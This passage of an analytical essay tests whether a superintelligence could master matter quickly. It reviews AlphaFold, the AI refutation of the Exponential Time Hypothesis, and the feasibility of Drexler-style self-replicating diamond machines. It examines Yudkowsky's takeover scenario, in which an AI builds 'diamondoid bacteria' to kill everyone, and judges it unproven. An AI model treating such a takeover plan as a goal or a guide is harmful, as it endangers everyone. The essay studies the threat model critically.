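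In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out how strange it is that proteins fold at all. If a chain has 100 amino acids and each can sit in three positions relative to its neighbour, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. A chain that tried ten trillion shapes a second would need more than 10²⁷ years to try them all, yet many proteins fold in well under a second.

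Levinthal concluded that the protein chain does not search at random. If a lock has 100 dials of three positions each and opens only when every dial is right, a thief may need 3¹⁰⁰ attempts. If each dial also clicks when it is right, 300 attempts are enough. Robert Zwanzig and colleagues calculated in 1992 that a small energy penalty for each wrong position, which works like a faint click, brings a protein's folding time down to something biologically reasonable. Levinthal's paradox therefore rules out blind search, both for the protein and for anyone trying to predict its shape, but not prediction by other methods.

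### Why a proof of hardness did not stop AlphaFold

Computer scientists had a more rigorous reason for pessimism. They usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. P is the class of such problems. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, whether or not one can find an answer that quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question.

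In 1998 two teams proved that protein folding is NP-hard in a model that reduces a protein to a string of beads on a grid. Some beads avoid water and some don't, and the best fold puts as many water-avoiding beads as possible next to one another. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved this for a three-dimensional grid, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues for a two-dimensional one. If P and NP are different, no computer can find the best fold of every such string in polynomial time, even if a superintelligence programs it.

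Yudkowsky recalls that when he first described his scenario, critics asked how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers. DeepMind answered that objection in 2020 with AlphaFold 2, at a contest where teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about one ten-billionth of a metre, which is less than the width of a carbon atom and about a third of the next best team's error. AlphaFold 2 can predict the structure of a typical protein in minutes on an ordinary graphics processor.

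AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure without simulating the chain as it folds. It first collects related proteins from other species and lines up their sequences. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other useful, so the two positions tend to change together over millions of years. The system uses these patterns to estimate which parts of the chain lie close together. It then places the amino acids in three dimensions and feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century.

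The 1998 proofs are still correct, but they concern the worst case of finding a chain's best possible shape exactly. Natural proteins are far from a random sample of possible chains. A real chain has no magical way to solve an NP-hard problem either, so if its best shape were hard to find, it would usually get stuck in another shape and be of little use to a cell. Evolution has therefore tended to keep chains that fold easily. Biologists also want the shape that the protein actually adopts, which need not be the best possible one, and they can tolerate small errors.

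AlphaFold 2, a system far short of superintelligence, showed that the critics were wrong about the computing power needed. But it gives less support to the idea that a superintelligence could infer almost everything from very little data. John Jumper and colleagues, who built it, found that its accuracy dropped sharply when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare. It solved the problem for the kinds of protein that already had evolutionary and laboratory data.

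### From predicting proteins to designing them

A correctly predicted shape leaves much about a protein unexplained. AlphaFold 2 normally gives a single static structure, but many proteins work by switching between shapes, and some have long stretches with no fixed shape. The structure also doesn't show what the protein does in a cell, how quickly it does it, or what a single mutation would change.

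Designing a protein is in one respect easier than predicting the shape of a given one, because the designer can pick a chain that folds dependably from the enormous number that might do the job. Designers have made the most progress with binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target. In 2022 they often had to test thousands of candidates to find a few that worked. Martin Pacesa and colleagues reported in 2025 that between 10 and 100 per cent of the designs from their program BindCraft bound successfully, depending on the target, with an average of 46 per cent. By 2026 this kind of design had become fairly routine.

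A binding protein only has to stick to its target, while an enzyme also has to help break or form a bond, release the product and return to its starting shape. When David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed new enzymes in 2025, it got better results by checking each design against every step of the reaction instead of a single shape. Molecular motors and assembly machines go through longer cycles, in which one badly timed step can stop the machine. Designers have far fewer measurements of such movements than of static structures, and they still test their designs in the laboratory.

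### The switches puzzle and its supposed floor

Proteins got around a proven limit because the proof did not apply to them. With 3-SAT, the limit itself turned out to be false.

3-SAT asks whether a panel of switches can be set to satisfy every rule on a list. Each rule gives a position for each of three switches, and it holds if at least one of the three is in the right position. A single rule is easy to satisfy, since seven of the eight settings of its three switches will do, but the rules share switches, so satisfying one can break another. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), an article in the newspaper *China Science Daily*, uses this picture and notes that many practical problems in chip design, scheduling and cryptography translate into the same form. Checking a proposed setting is easy, because one only has to go down the list, but finding one that works may not be.

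With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings to try. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps. By August 2026 the record was about 1.307ⁿ, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems. All three can be written as 2^(cn), with c equal to 1, then 0.69, then 0.39. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, was the conjecture that c cannot fall below some number greater than zero. Under ETH, researchers could keep lowering c, but the exponent would always grow in proportion to n.

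Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives reasons why people believed in limits like this, in notes that one of the blog's writers had drafted two years earlier on P versus NP and two similar conjectures about smaller problems. The first reason for all three is that many people had looked for a faster algorithm without finding one, which the writer calls "not mathematical evidence". There is a further reason to believe that P differs from NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would provide one for every problem in NP, and the writer finds it hard to believe that all of them are easy. The two smaller conjectures have no comparable support.

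### How ETH fell, and how little it changed in practice

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the algorithm on October 16, 2026. The "o(n)" stands for any quantity that grows more slowly than n. The model produced 14 million tokens of output and had no human input, though researchers later helped it improve the presentation. Ten days later, OpenAI announced its own refutation of the conjecture that no such algorithm exists, with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

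Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Leaving out a polynomial factor, it is

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

where the O hides a constant. As n grows, log log n divided by √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Computer scientists call such a running time subexponential.

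A simpler subexponential formula, 2^(n/log n), shows what that can mean for a panel of 1,000 switches. (It is only an illustration, as is the polynomial method in the last row, and the logarithms are to base 2.)

| Method | Steps for n switches | Steps for 1,000 switches |
|---|---|---|
| Try every setting | 2ⁿ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| Algorithm of 1985 | 1.618ⁿ | 2⁶⁹⁴ |
| Record in August 2026 | 1.307ⁿ | 2³⁸⁶ |
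| Illustrative subexponential method | 2^(n/log n) | 2¹⁰⁰ |
| Illustrative polynomial method | n³ | 2³⁰ |

Going from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps to 2¹⁰⁰ is a huge improvement, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. With the polynomial method, the same machine would need about a billionth of a second.

The real algorithm is much worse than the illustration at this size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien calculated that it does nothing cleverer than try every setting for any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables (the switches) and clauses (the rules). For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Better engineering could lower that threshold, but even with the formula's hidden constant set to one, the algorithm would not beat the old record until n passed about 2⁵⁶⁰.

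For 3-SAT, as for proteins, the worst case was a poor guide to the cases people cared about. Practical solvers set switches one by one, and when they reach a contradiction, they work out which choices caused it and add a rule forbidding that combination. Some puzzles still defeat them, but they were already routinely solving industrial ones with huge numbers of switches when ETH was widely believed. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat these solvers. He also asks what a proof that P equals NP would let people do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't do already.

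The refutation does not carry over to the rest of NP. Fortnow explains that it does not help with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities and takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, because translating it into 3-SAT needs too many switches. If 100 cities became 10,000 switches, the illustrative formula would give about 2⁷⁵⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ for the direct method.

Researchers had also used ETH and its stronger variant, SETH, to show that many other algorithms were close to the best possible. For example, if ETH was true, no method of finding k people in a large crowd who all know one another could be much faster than checking every possible group. Those conclusions have lost their support, but Fortnow points out that they may still be correct.

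### AI has also proved that some limits are real

AI has also proved a conjectured limit, so we can't conclude from ETH that such limits generally fall once AI works on them. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, which settled 372 major open problems, included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. For many optimisation problems, the conjecture implies that even a slightly better approximation than the standard methods give is NP-hard. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports this result and one that went the other way. Most researchers had expected a negative answer to a question about quantum computing that he had helped to pose in 2007, but the AI proved that the answer was positive.

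In November, Anthropic's and then OpenAI's models proved another limit, within a day of each other. A computer can easily calculate the determinant of a square grid of numbers, which is a certain sum of products in which some terms have minus signs. The permanent is the same sum without the minus signs. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a polynomial number of steps. The models proved this for ordinary numbers and nearly all other number systems. Researchers had long regarded this as a warm-up for proving that P and NP are different.

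P versus NP remains open. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he lowered his confidence that P and NP are different from 97 to 95 per cent when ETH fell, then raised it to 96 after the November proof. These changes are small for such large results, but they make sense if belief in P ≠ NP depends on more than a record of failed attempts, as the notes on *Computational Complexity* suggest.

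Expert forecasts of what AI could do were much less accurate than expert beliefs about mathematics. In 2022, Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of one of his informal proofs and verifying it. Less than five years later, AI was finding proofs itself. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a dinner guest asking whether AI was still several years away from proving that hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. News that an Anthropic model had proved it came the next morning.

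These results support the ceiling premise, and they are also evidence against treating AI's current abilities as a guide to its limits. But there are still many problems that AI can't solve. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems that the company gave it in October. That is an extraordinary score on questions that had defeated human specialists, but a list of successes alone would mislead readers about how often AI solves problems thought to be out of reach.

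Breaking a long-standing barrier can also have little practical effect. One of the October papers gives the first improvement since the 1960s to the running time of the Fourier transform, a calculation central to signal processing. It replaces a factor of log n with log n raised to a power of about 0.9999999999999. Even for a billion numbers, that saves far less than a billionth of the running time. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects that people who came to understand the ideas behind them would eventually find some.

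### Checking an answer without understanding it

The 3-SAT proof bears on magic in this argument's sense, since people could have the complete proof and still not follow it. According to 许, Impagliazzo called the first version that OpenAI sent him completely unreadable, and he and his colleagues prepared a clearer one before the release. Within two days of the announcement, two other researchers had posted simplified proofs. The proof is therefore a weaker case than the air conditioner in the thirteenth century, because specialists could learn its new ideas quickly once they knew there was something to learn.

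They also did not have to understand the proof to know that it was right. Lean checks each step mechanically, so people only need to confirm that the theorem's statement means what they think it means. Szeider checked the statement of OpenAI's theorem and found that it correctly expresses a slightly weaker but still subexponential bound.

AlphaFold 2 had no such checker, but it had 170,000 measured structures to learn from and a contest with known answers to test it. A wholly new kind of machine, built from atoms, might have neither. No program can certify that it will work the way Lean certifies a proof, because its success depends on facts about matter as well as on logic, and a simulation is only as good as its approximations. It is unclear how much laboratory work a superintelligence would need to fill these gaps. Earlier supposed limits proved wrong, which is a good reason not to assume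 that the amount is large. But the successes in mathematics and protein folding required no new laboratory work, so they are poor evidence that it is small.

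## Self-replicating machines made of diamond

The standard example of seemingly magical power over matter is a machine the size of a bacterium that can copy itself. In Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a superintelligence orders custom proteins from laboratories and uses them to build simple molecular machines. These build tougher machines, and the last generation is what he calls "diamondoid bacteria". Diamondoid materials are stiff, densely bonded carbon frameworks like those in diamond. In this scenario, the machines run on sunlight, take their raw materials from the air, and multiply until they have spread worldwide and can kill everyone at once.

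Yudkowsky calls this scenario a lower bound rather than a prediction. He means that a superintelligence could do at least this well and would choose another plan only if it found a better one. The scenario is a lower bound only if some level of intelligence could produce these machines. AlphaFold has since shown that protein shapes can be predicted, which was once in doubt, but the harder question of whether anyone could use proteins to start building machines out of diamond remains open.

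### Machines that already exist

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins the case for feasibility with living cells. Algae are microscopic, solar-powered factories that copy themselves. Many strains double in ten to twenty hours, and one recent strain takes just over two. Inside every cell, ribosomes read instructions copied from genes and join amino acids in the order specified. A protein called kinesin carries cargo along fibres in the cell, taking up to 200 steps a second. Cells can also use proteins to make other materials, such as bone and the lignin that stiffens wood.

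Cells are proof that tiny self-copying machines are possible in principle, but they work in water, with soft parts and a limited set of building blocks. They don't prove that a machine made of diamond could copy itself, just as birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible but not that any particular aeroplane design would work.

To show that engineers might go beyond biology, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 estimate of how small a library could be. He calculated that, at 100 atoms per bit, all the world's books, about 10¹⁵ bits, would fit in a cube an eighth of a millimetre wide. He knew the estimate was cautious because DNA uses only about 50 atoms per bit. By the supplement's figures, a modern two-terabyte memory card holds 1/57 as much data in a space 0.6 millimetres wide, so it is about 6,000 times less dense. Feynman's method was a good guide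 to what physics allows, but engineers haven't reached his figure after more than sixty years.

Drexler applied the same kind of reasoning to machinery in *Nanosystems* (1992). The book's central idea is mechanosynthesis, in which a machine positions reactive molecules so that they bond exactly where the designer wants. One design is a set of planetary gears with about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as a molecule of haemoglobin. Small parts also work fast, because an arm a million times shorter makes a million times as many strokes per second if its tip moves at the same speed. Drexler calculated that molecular factories could double their own mass in about an hour.

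Drexler made cautious assumptions where he could. His computer designs use sliding diamond rods because in 1992 those were easier to analyse than electronic circuits of the same size. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, was similarly cautious when he designed an artificial red blood cell in 1998. It is a hollow sphere a thousandth of a millimetre wide that stores oxygen at 1,000 atmospheres, a hundredth of the pressure he thought its diamond or corundum shell could bear. He calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells.

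These calculations describe finished machines. An engineer can work out how fast a rocket would fly before anyone knows how to build its engine, and the answer may well be right. But the answer is a lower bound on how well rockets can perform, and is little evidence of whether a particular workshop could build one.

### Why living things contain no diamond

If diamond machinery would be so much better, it is fair to ask why nothing has evolved it in almost four billion years. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that evolution can only change designs in small steps, each of which has to be useful when it appears. The time a helpful mutation takes to spread through a population is roughly

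generations ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

where N is the size of the population and s is the advantage the mutation gives. In a population of 100,000, a mutation that gives its carriers a 3 per cent advantage takes about 768 generations. Changes that help only in combination are much harder to obtain. If a design needs five genes and a tenth of the population carries each one, only one individual in 100,000 has all five. An arm that positions atoms is no use until it is complete, so evolution might never produce one even if an engineer would find it easy.

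This is a good explanation of why evolution misses some designs, but chemistry could also explain the absence of diamond. Organisms do use hard materials, including silica in the shells of diatoms and calcium carbonate in those of molluscs. Diamond is much more difficult to make at ordinary temperatures, because the carbon has to arrive in a highly reactive form that would attack the enzymes handling it. Both explanations predict no diamond in living things, so its absence is little help in deciding between them.

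Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that protein is a weak material. They write that folded proteins hold together mostly through the molecular equivalent of "static cling", meaning van der Waals forces, the faint attraction between neighbouring molecules. They say evolution favoured protein because a loosely folded chain usually still works after a small change, so mutations can produce many useful variants.

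Biochemists would object to the phrase if it referred to the whole molecule. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, link a protein's amino acids into a chain, and they are comparable in strength to the bonds in diamond. Van der Waals attraction is only one of the weaker forces that hold the chain in its folded shape. Oily parts of the chain also gather away from the surrounding water, and hydrogen bonds link one stretch to another. Some proteins are also held in shape by sulphur bridges, which are covalent. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement acknowledges the covalent chain and the sulphur bridges in a footnote.

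Bond energies support a narrower version of the claim. Breaking a carbon–carbon bond takes about half an attojoule (0.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules), while breaking a hydrogen bond in a protein typically takes a few hundredths of that. But large numbers of weak bonds can make a strong material. Hydrogen bonds hold together the tiny crystals in spider silk, which is about as strong in tension as many high-grade steels. Protein falls much further behind diamond in stiffness, by a factor of hundreds, and in heat resistance.

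Some of this softness is useful, because enzymes usually have to change shape as they work. Diamond would make a much better girder than protein, but not necessarily a better enzyme.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of Drexler's machines was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. In 2001 he wrote *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* for *Scientific American*, which summed up his view of how soon such robots would arrive as "The simple answer is never".

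Smalley made two objections. The first, which he called the "fat fingers" problem, is that a machine could not fit enough fingers around a chemical reaction to control it fully. The atoms near the reacting site all affect one another, so the machine would need to hold many of them at once, with fingers that are also made of atoms. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, is that an atom would often bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

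*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters between the two men. Drexler replied to Smalley that he had never proposed machines with fingers that grip individual atoms. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are already bonded to their neighbours. He argued that fingers cannot be essential, because enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without them.

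Smalley accepted Drexler's comparison with enzymes but argued that it limited what the machines could make. Enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make anything that water destroys, and biology has never produced a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If Drexler had in mind an enzyme-like chemistry that works without water, Smalley asked him to describe it.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring the reactants together in a vacuum. Holding them in position would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. He expected each arm to perform millions of reactions a second.

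In his last letter, Smalley conceded that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He expected the list of reactions that work reliably this way to be "a very, very short list". This was a much better objection than the one about fingers, because an experiment could test it.

Drexler also defended a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's argument requires. By 2003 he was describing desktop factories, with "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Such a factory can rely on a power supply, purified materials and a sealed chamber, while Yudkowsky's machine would have to carry all of these in a body the size of a bacterium.

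### Placing atoms by mechanical force

In the early 2000s, Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to develop diamond mechanosynthesis. They planned to place atoms on diamond, then build complex parts, and then run many tools in parallel by 2023. Commercial nanofactories would follow by 2030. Almost all of their published work was theoretical.

One of their simulations illustrates the sticky fingers problem. A tool carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface, where the pair bonds readily. The pair is then attached to both, and either attachment can break when the tool pulls away. Leaving the pair on the diamond took about one electronvolt more energy than tearing it off again. (Breaking a strong chemical bond takes around four or five electronvolts.) A tool that held the pair with germanium atoms failed in four out of five simulated attempts,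 and a silicon version failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation by the collaboration, the germanium tool always worked, but nobody ran the experiment that would have settled the matter.

The collaboration's one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Diamond surfaces are so hard to image at the atomic scale that the researchers could not have told whether an attempt had succeeded. They moved to silicon, where they used a fine tip to flip pairs of atoms back and forth. The project had ended by the early 2010s without placing a single atom on diamond.

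Progress resumed at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote its three main papers, according to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*. The company's method reverses the usual arrangement of a scanning tunnelling microscope. An ordinary one moves a sharp metal needle over a surface and measures a tiny electric current, but the operator seldom knows how the atoms at the needle's tip are arranged. In CBN's version, tall molecules stand on a flat piece of silicon, and a blunt silicon probe with a clean, flat end moves above them. Each molecule acts as a needle that images the probe's end, and can also add atoms to the probe or remove them.

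The main tool is a rigid cage, made mostly of carbon atoms, with three legs and a head of two more carbon atoms. An iodine atom caps the head until the researchers knock it off with a voltage, which leaves the carbon ready to react. They then set the voltage to zero and lower the probe towards the tool in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, less than half the length of a chemical bond.

Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, used this method to remove one chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. Their calculations show why a mechanical push is enough. The hydrogen atom has about two electronvolts less energy on the tool than on the silicon, but a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts stops it from crossing when the tool and silicon are far apart. The barrier shrinks as the probe comes closer, and once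 it disappears, the atom moves across even at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

In May 2026 the company reported that it could add atoms too. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed pairs of carbon atoms on silicon that they had covered with hydrogen, after clearing two hydrogen atoms from each target site. They also extended some of the pairs into chains of four. To build two such chains side by side, they needed four successful steps:

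| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place the first carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair to four atoms | 27 of 32 | 84% |

If the four steps are independent, the chance of completing them all on the first attempt is the product of these rates, or about 70 per cent. The largest pattern in the paper is an X made of nine carbon pairs (18 atoms).

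Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same tool on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. They then replaced the germanium atom in the cage with carbon, which holds the head more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin (−196 °C). They used it to cut an L-shaped pattern about ten atoms in size and, in one case, to remove a stray atom left by an earlier step.

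The result on bare silicon would not have surprised Smalley, but the other results count against him. The tools do let go, and changing the tool or the surface can make an unreliable reaction reliable. His short list now has at least four entries: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, adding carbon to silicon and bonding carbon to carbon. Still, the products are flat patterns and short chains on silicon, not diamond. The company has not made the raw data for the June paper public because it regards them as its intellectual property.

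Other laboratories have started to use AI for such work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that manipulates individual molecules. *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* (Adrien, 2026) reports that the system took more than 25 hours to assemble one structure.

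### Leaving the vacuum chamber

CBN's experiments take place in a vacuum with about three trillion times less pressure than the air outside. Yudkowsky's machines would have to work in the open, at ordinary temperatures, where warm atoms never stop moving. The typical distance by which heat shakes the tip of an arm is

x = √(k_B T / k)

where T is the temperature above absolute zero, k is the stiffness of the arm and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre shakes by about 0.02 nanometres. That is tolerable, since carbon atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart. An arm that is a hundred times floppier shakes by 0.2 nanometres, so it could easily put an atom in the wrong place. Cooling the floppy arm to 4 kelvin brings the shaking back to about 0.02.

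Drexler wanted diamond largely for this stiffness. But the first machines in Yudkowsky's scenario are made of protein, so they would have to make stiff parts without having any. Drexler proposed reaching diamond gradually, with each generation of machines controlling chemistry a little better than the last. The first step is possible, because proteins already direct the growth of bone and shell. Nobody has worked out the remaining steps.

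Sceptics also doubt that dry machinery could work at this scale. The attraction between surfaces is strong compared with the weight and momentum of such small parts, so the parts would tend to clump together. Cells avoid this by being filled with water. Drexler's designs keep the parts in a vacuum, cap their surfaces with hydrogen so that they do not bond, and make them stiff enough to resist the remaining attraction. A free-living machine would then have to bring in carbon dioxide without letting any other gas reach its tools. Every gate would leak a little, and pumping the gas out would take energy.

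The tools also need energy. Human chemists supply each CBN tool with its reactive head already attached, and the tool is spent once it gives up its carbon. A self-copying machine would have to reload its tools billions of times, starting from carbon dioxide, one of the least reactive carbon compounds. Cells do this kind of work with enzymes that change shape. Some critics conclude that controlled chemistry always requires such enzymes, and that a working nanobot would therefore be an ordinary cell whose added arms were useless.

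That goes too far. CBN's rigid cage carries out selective reactions without being an enzyme, because the microscope's pushing and pulling supplies the energy that an enzyme would get by changing shape. Machines could also send power through a wall by electricity or a moving rod without opening a gate. In many of their objections, critics find a problem with one design without considering designs that change several things together. But this only shows that the critics have not proved the machine impossible, and someone would still have to find a design that solves all the problems at once.

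Errors may be the hardest obstacle to building such a machine. A machine weighing a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a small bacterium, would contain around 50 billion carbon atoms, and placing them in pairs would take 25 billion steps. An even chance of finishing without a mistake would require an error rate of no more than about one in 36 billion steps. CBN's best result is a hundred successes in a row, which shows only that the failure rate is probably below 3 per cent.

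Life does not achieve such accuracy either. Ribosomes get roughly one in every few thousand amino acids wrong, but most of these errors do no harm, and cells destroy many of the faulty proteins. Cells also proofread their DNA, where accuracy matters more. Drexler likewise planned for spare parts that take over when others fail. A diamond machine would therefore need a design that tolerates errors, or a way to find and repair them. CBN's removal of one stray atom is only a first step towards such repair.

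Speed is less of an obstacle, at least in theory. To place 25 billion pairs in an hour, a machine would have to place seven million a second. If Drexler is right that arms could work at megahertz frequencies, seven of them would be enough.

### Seventy doublings

Self-copying makes these machines alarming because a tiny start quickly becomes irrelevant. Going from a trillionth of a gram to a thousand tonnes means multiplying the mass by 10²¹, and

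log₂(10²¹) ≈ 70

So 70 doublings are enough. That takes 70 days at one doubling a day, a rate that many algae can match, or just under three days at Drexler's rate of one an hour.

Algae have been able to replicate themselves for more than a billion years without burying the planet. They run short of nutrients such as iron, they shade one another, and other organisms eat them. Machines built mainly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen would not be limited by a shortage of iron, and nothing has evolved to eat diamond, but machines of any design would still need energy.

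In a paper on "global ecophagy", the consumption of the living world by self-copying machines, Freitas (2000) assumed that such machines would use about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they built. That is a reasonable figure, as extracting a kilogram of carbon from carbon dioxide takes at least 33. With his figure and one doubling an hour, the power needed grows like this:

| Doublings | Total mass | Time | Power during the last doubling |
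|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 gram | 1.7 days | 15 watts |
| 70 | 1,200 tonnes | 2.9 days | 16 gigawatts, about as much as 16 large nuclear reactors |
| 81 | 2.4 million tonnes | 3.4 days | 34 terawatts, more than humanity uses |
| 93 | 10 billion tonnes | 3.9 days | 140,000 terawatts, more than all the sunlight the Earth absorbs |

Hourly doubling would therefore have to stop within about a day after the machines reached a total mass of a thousand tonnes. After that, the energy supply would limit their growth. If they covered the whole Earth and captured a fifth of the sunlight that reaches the ground, they would take about two months to build a trillion tonnes of diamond, which is roughly the dry mass of all living things.

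At the start, sunlight is a much weaker constraint. A machine one micrometre wide (a thousandth of a millimetre) with a mass of a trillionth of a gram needs 10⁻⁷ joules to build a copy. Averaged over day and night, about 200 watts of sunlight fall on each square metre of ground. If the machine captures a fifth of the sunlight that falls on it, it collects enough energy in 42 minutes. A machine ten times wider would need ten times as long, because it would have a thousand times the mass but only a hundred times the area.

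At that pace, the machines could cover the Earth in a layer one machine deep after 89 doublings, or about 2.6 days. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement similarly cites Freitas's paper for the result that machines living on air and sunlight could black out the sky in less than three days and also consume the biosphere. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares write that this figure is not a true limit in either direction, because Freitas made an overly pessimistic assumption about radiation damage. They suggest that the real minimum might be anywhere from three hours to thirty days.

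Three hours of sunlight would not supply enough energy. In that time, the Earth intercepts less than two megajoules for each kilogram of living matter, far short of the 33 needed to turn carbon dioxide into carbon. Machines could get more energy by burning what they consumed, but they would release it as heat almost at once.

The estimates of a few days have a different weakness. The machines have to travel, and winds take about two weeks to carry dust around the globe and roughly a year to mix the air of the two hemispheres. Machines that started in one place would crowd and shade one another long before they reached the other side of the world. To cover the Earth in three days, they would have to start in many places or have a fast way to move.

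Freitas emphasised waste heat. He calculated that machines consuming the biosphere slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4 °C would take around 20 months. A rough check gives a similar result. A trillion tonnes at 100 megajoules a kilogram comes to 10²³ joules. Spread over 20 months and the whole surface of the Earth, that is 3.7 watts per square metre, about the same as the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which climate scientists expect to cause roughly 3 °C of warming. Faster consumption would produce more heat and be easier to notice, and Freitas concluded that careful monitoring could catch every case he examined early enough to respond.

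The heat limit works best against machines that release stored energy. Burning dry plant matter yields only about 20 megajoules a kilogram, so machines that needed 100 megajoules a kilogram would have to get most of their energy elsewhere, presumably from the sun. The Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, so using it adds heat only where the machines are darker than whatever they cover. Solar machines might be easier to detect by the light they blocked than by their heat. Even after they were detected, there might be little time to stop them, because at one doubling an hour, a gram of machines would become a thousand tonnes in 30 hours.

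### What physics rules out and what nobody has shown

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Microscopic machines can copy themselves using sunlight and air | Biology shows this, with water and some minerals added. |
| Molecular machines can build to coded instructions | Biology shows this, mostly for proteins. |
| Mechanical force can place and bond chosen atoms | Experiments show this for small patterns on silicon, in a vacuum at −196 °C or below. |
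| Mechanical tools can build parts out of diamond | Nobody has demonstrated this. |
| A diamond machine can copy itself in the open air | Nobody has demonstrated this or published a complete design. No known law forbids it. |
| Such machines can double every hour until they reach a thousand tonnes | The energy supply would allow it, but only if the machine itself is possible. |
| Hourly doubling can continue until the machines outweigh all living things | Physics rules this out, because they would need more power than the Earth receives from the sun. |
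| Machines can turn the biosphere into diamond in three hours on sunlight | Physics rules this out. |

Yudkowsky's scenario does not depend on either of the impossible claims, since machines could be deadly long before they outweighed the biosphere. It does depend on a diamond machine that copies itself in the open air. Biology makes such a machine more plausible, and CBN's work has weakened one of the main objections to it. But the scenario is still not a lower bound, because a lower bound has to be something we know can be done.

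Yudkowsky and Soares say that their book's argument does not need nanotechnology, and the book's takeover story doesn't include it. This protects their conclusion, though not completely, if diamond machines turn out to be impossible. Yudkowsky chose this example because he thought engineers had already analysed it well enough to settle the point. If his best-studied example failed, readers could reasonably trust his less-studied ones somewhat less.

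## How many experiments a new technology needs

Even if self-copying diamond machines, or something equally powerful, are physically possible, a superintelligence would still have to develop them, and the matter premise requires it to do so quickly. Better hardware speeds up thinking, but a dish of cells takes days to grow no matter how intelligent the scientist is. The length of the project would therefore depend on how many tests it needed and how long they took.

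### Thinkism

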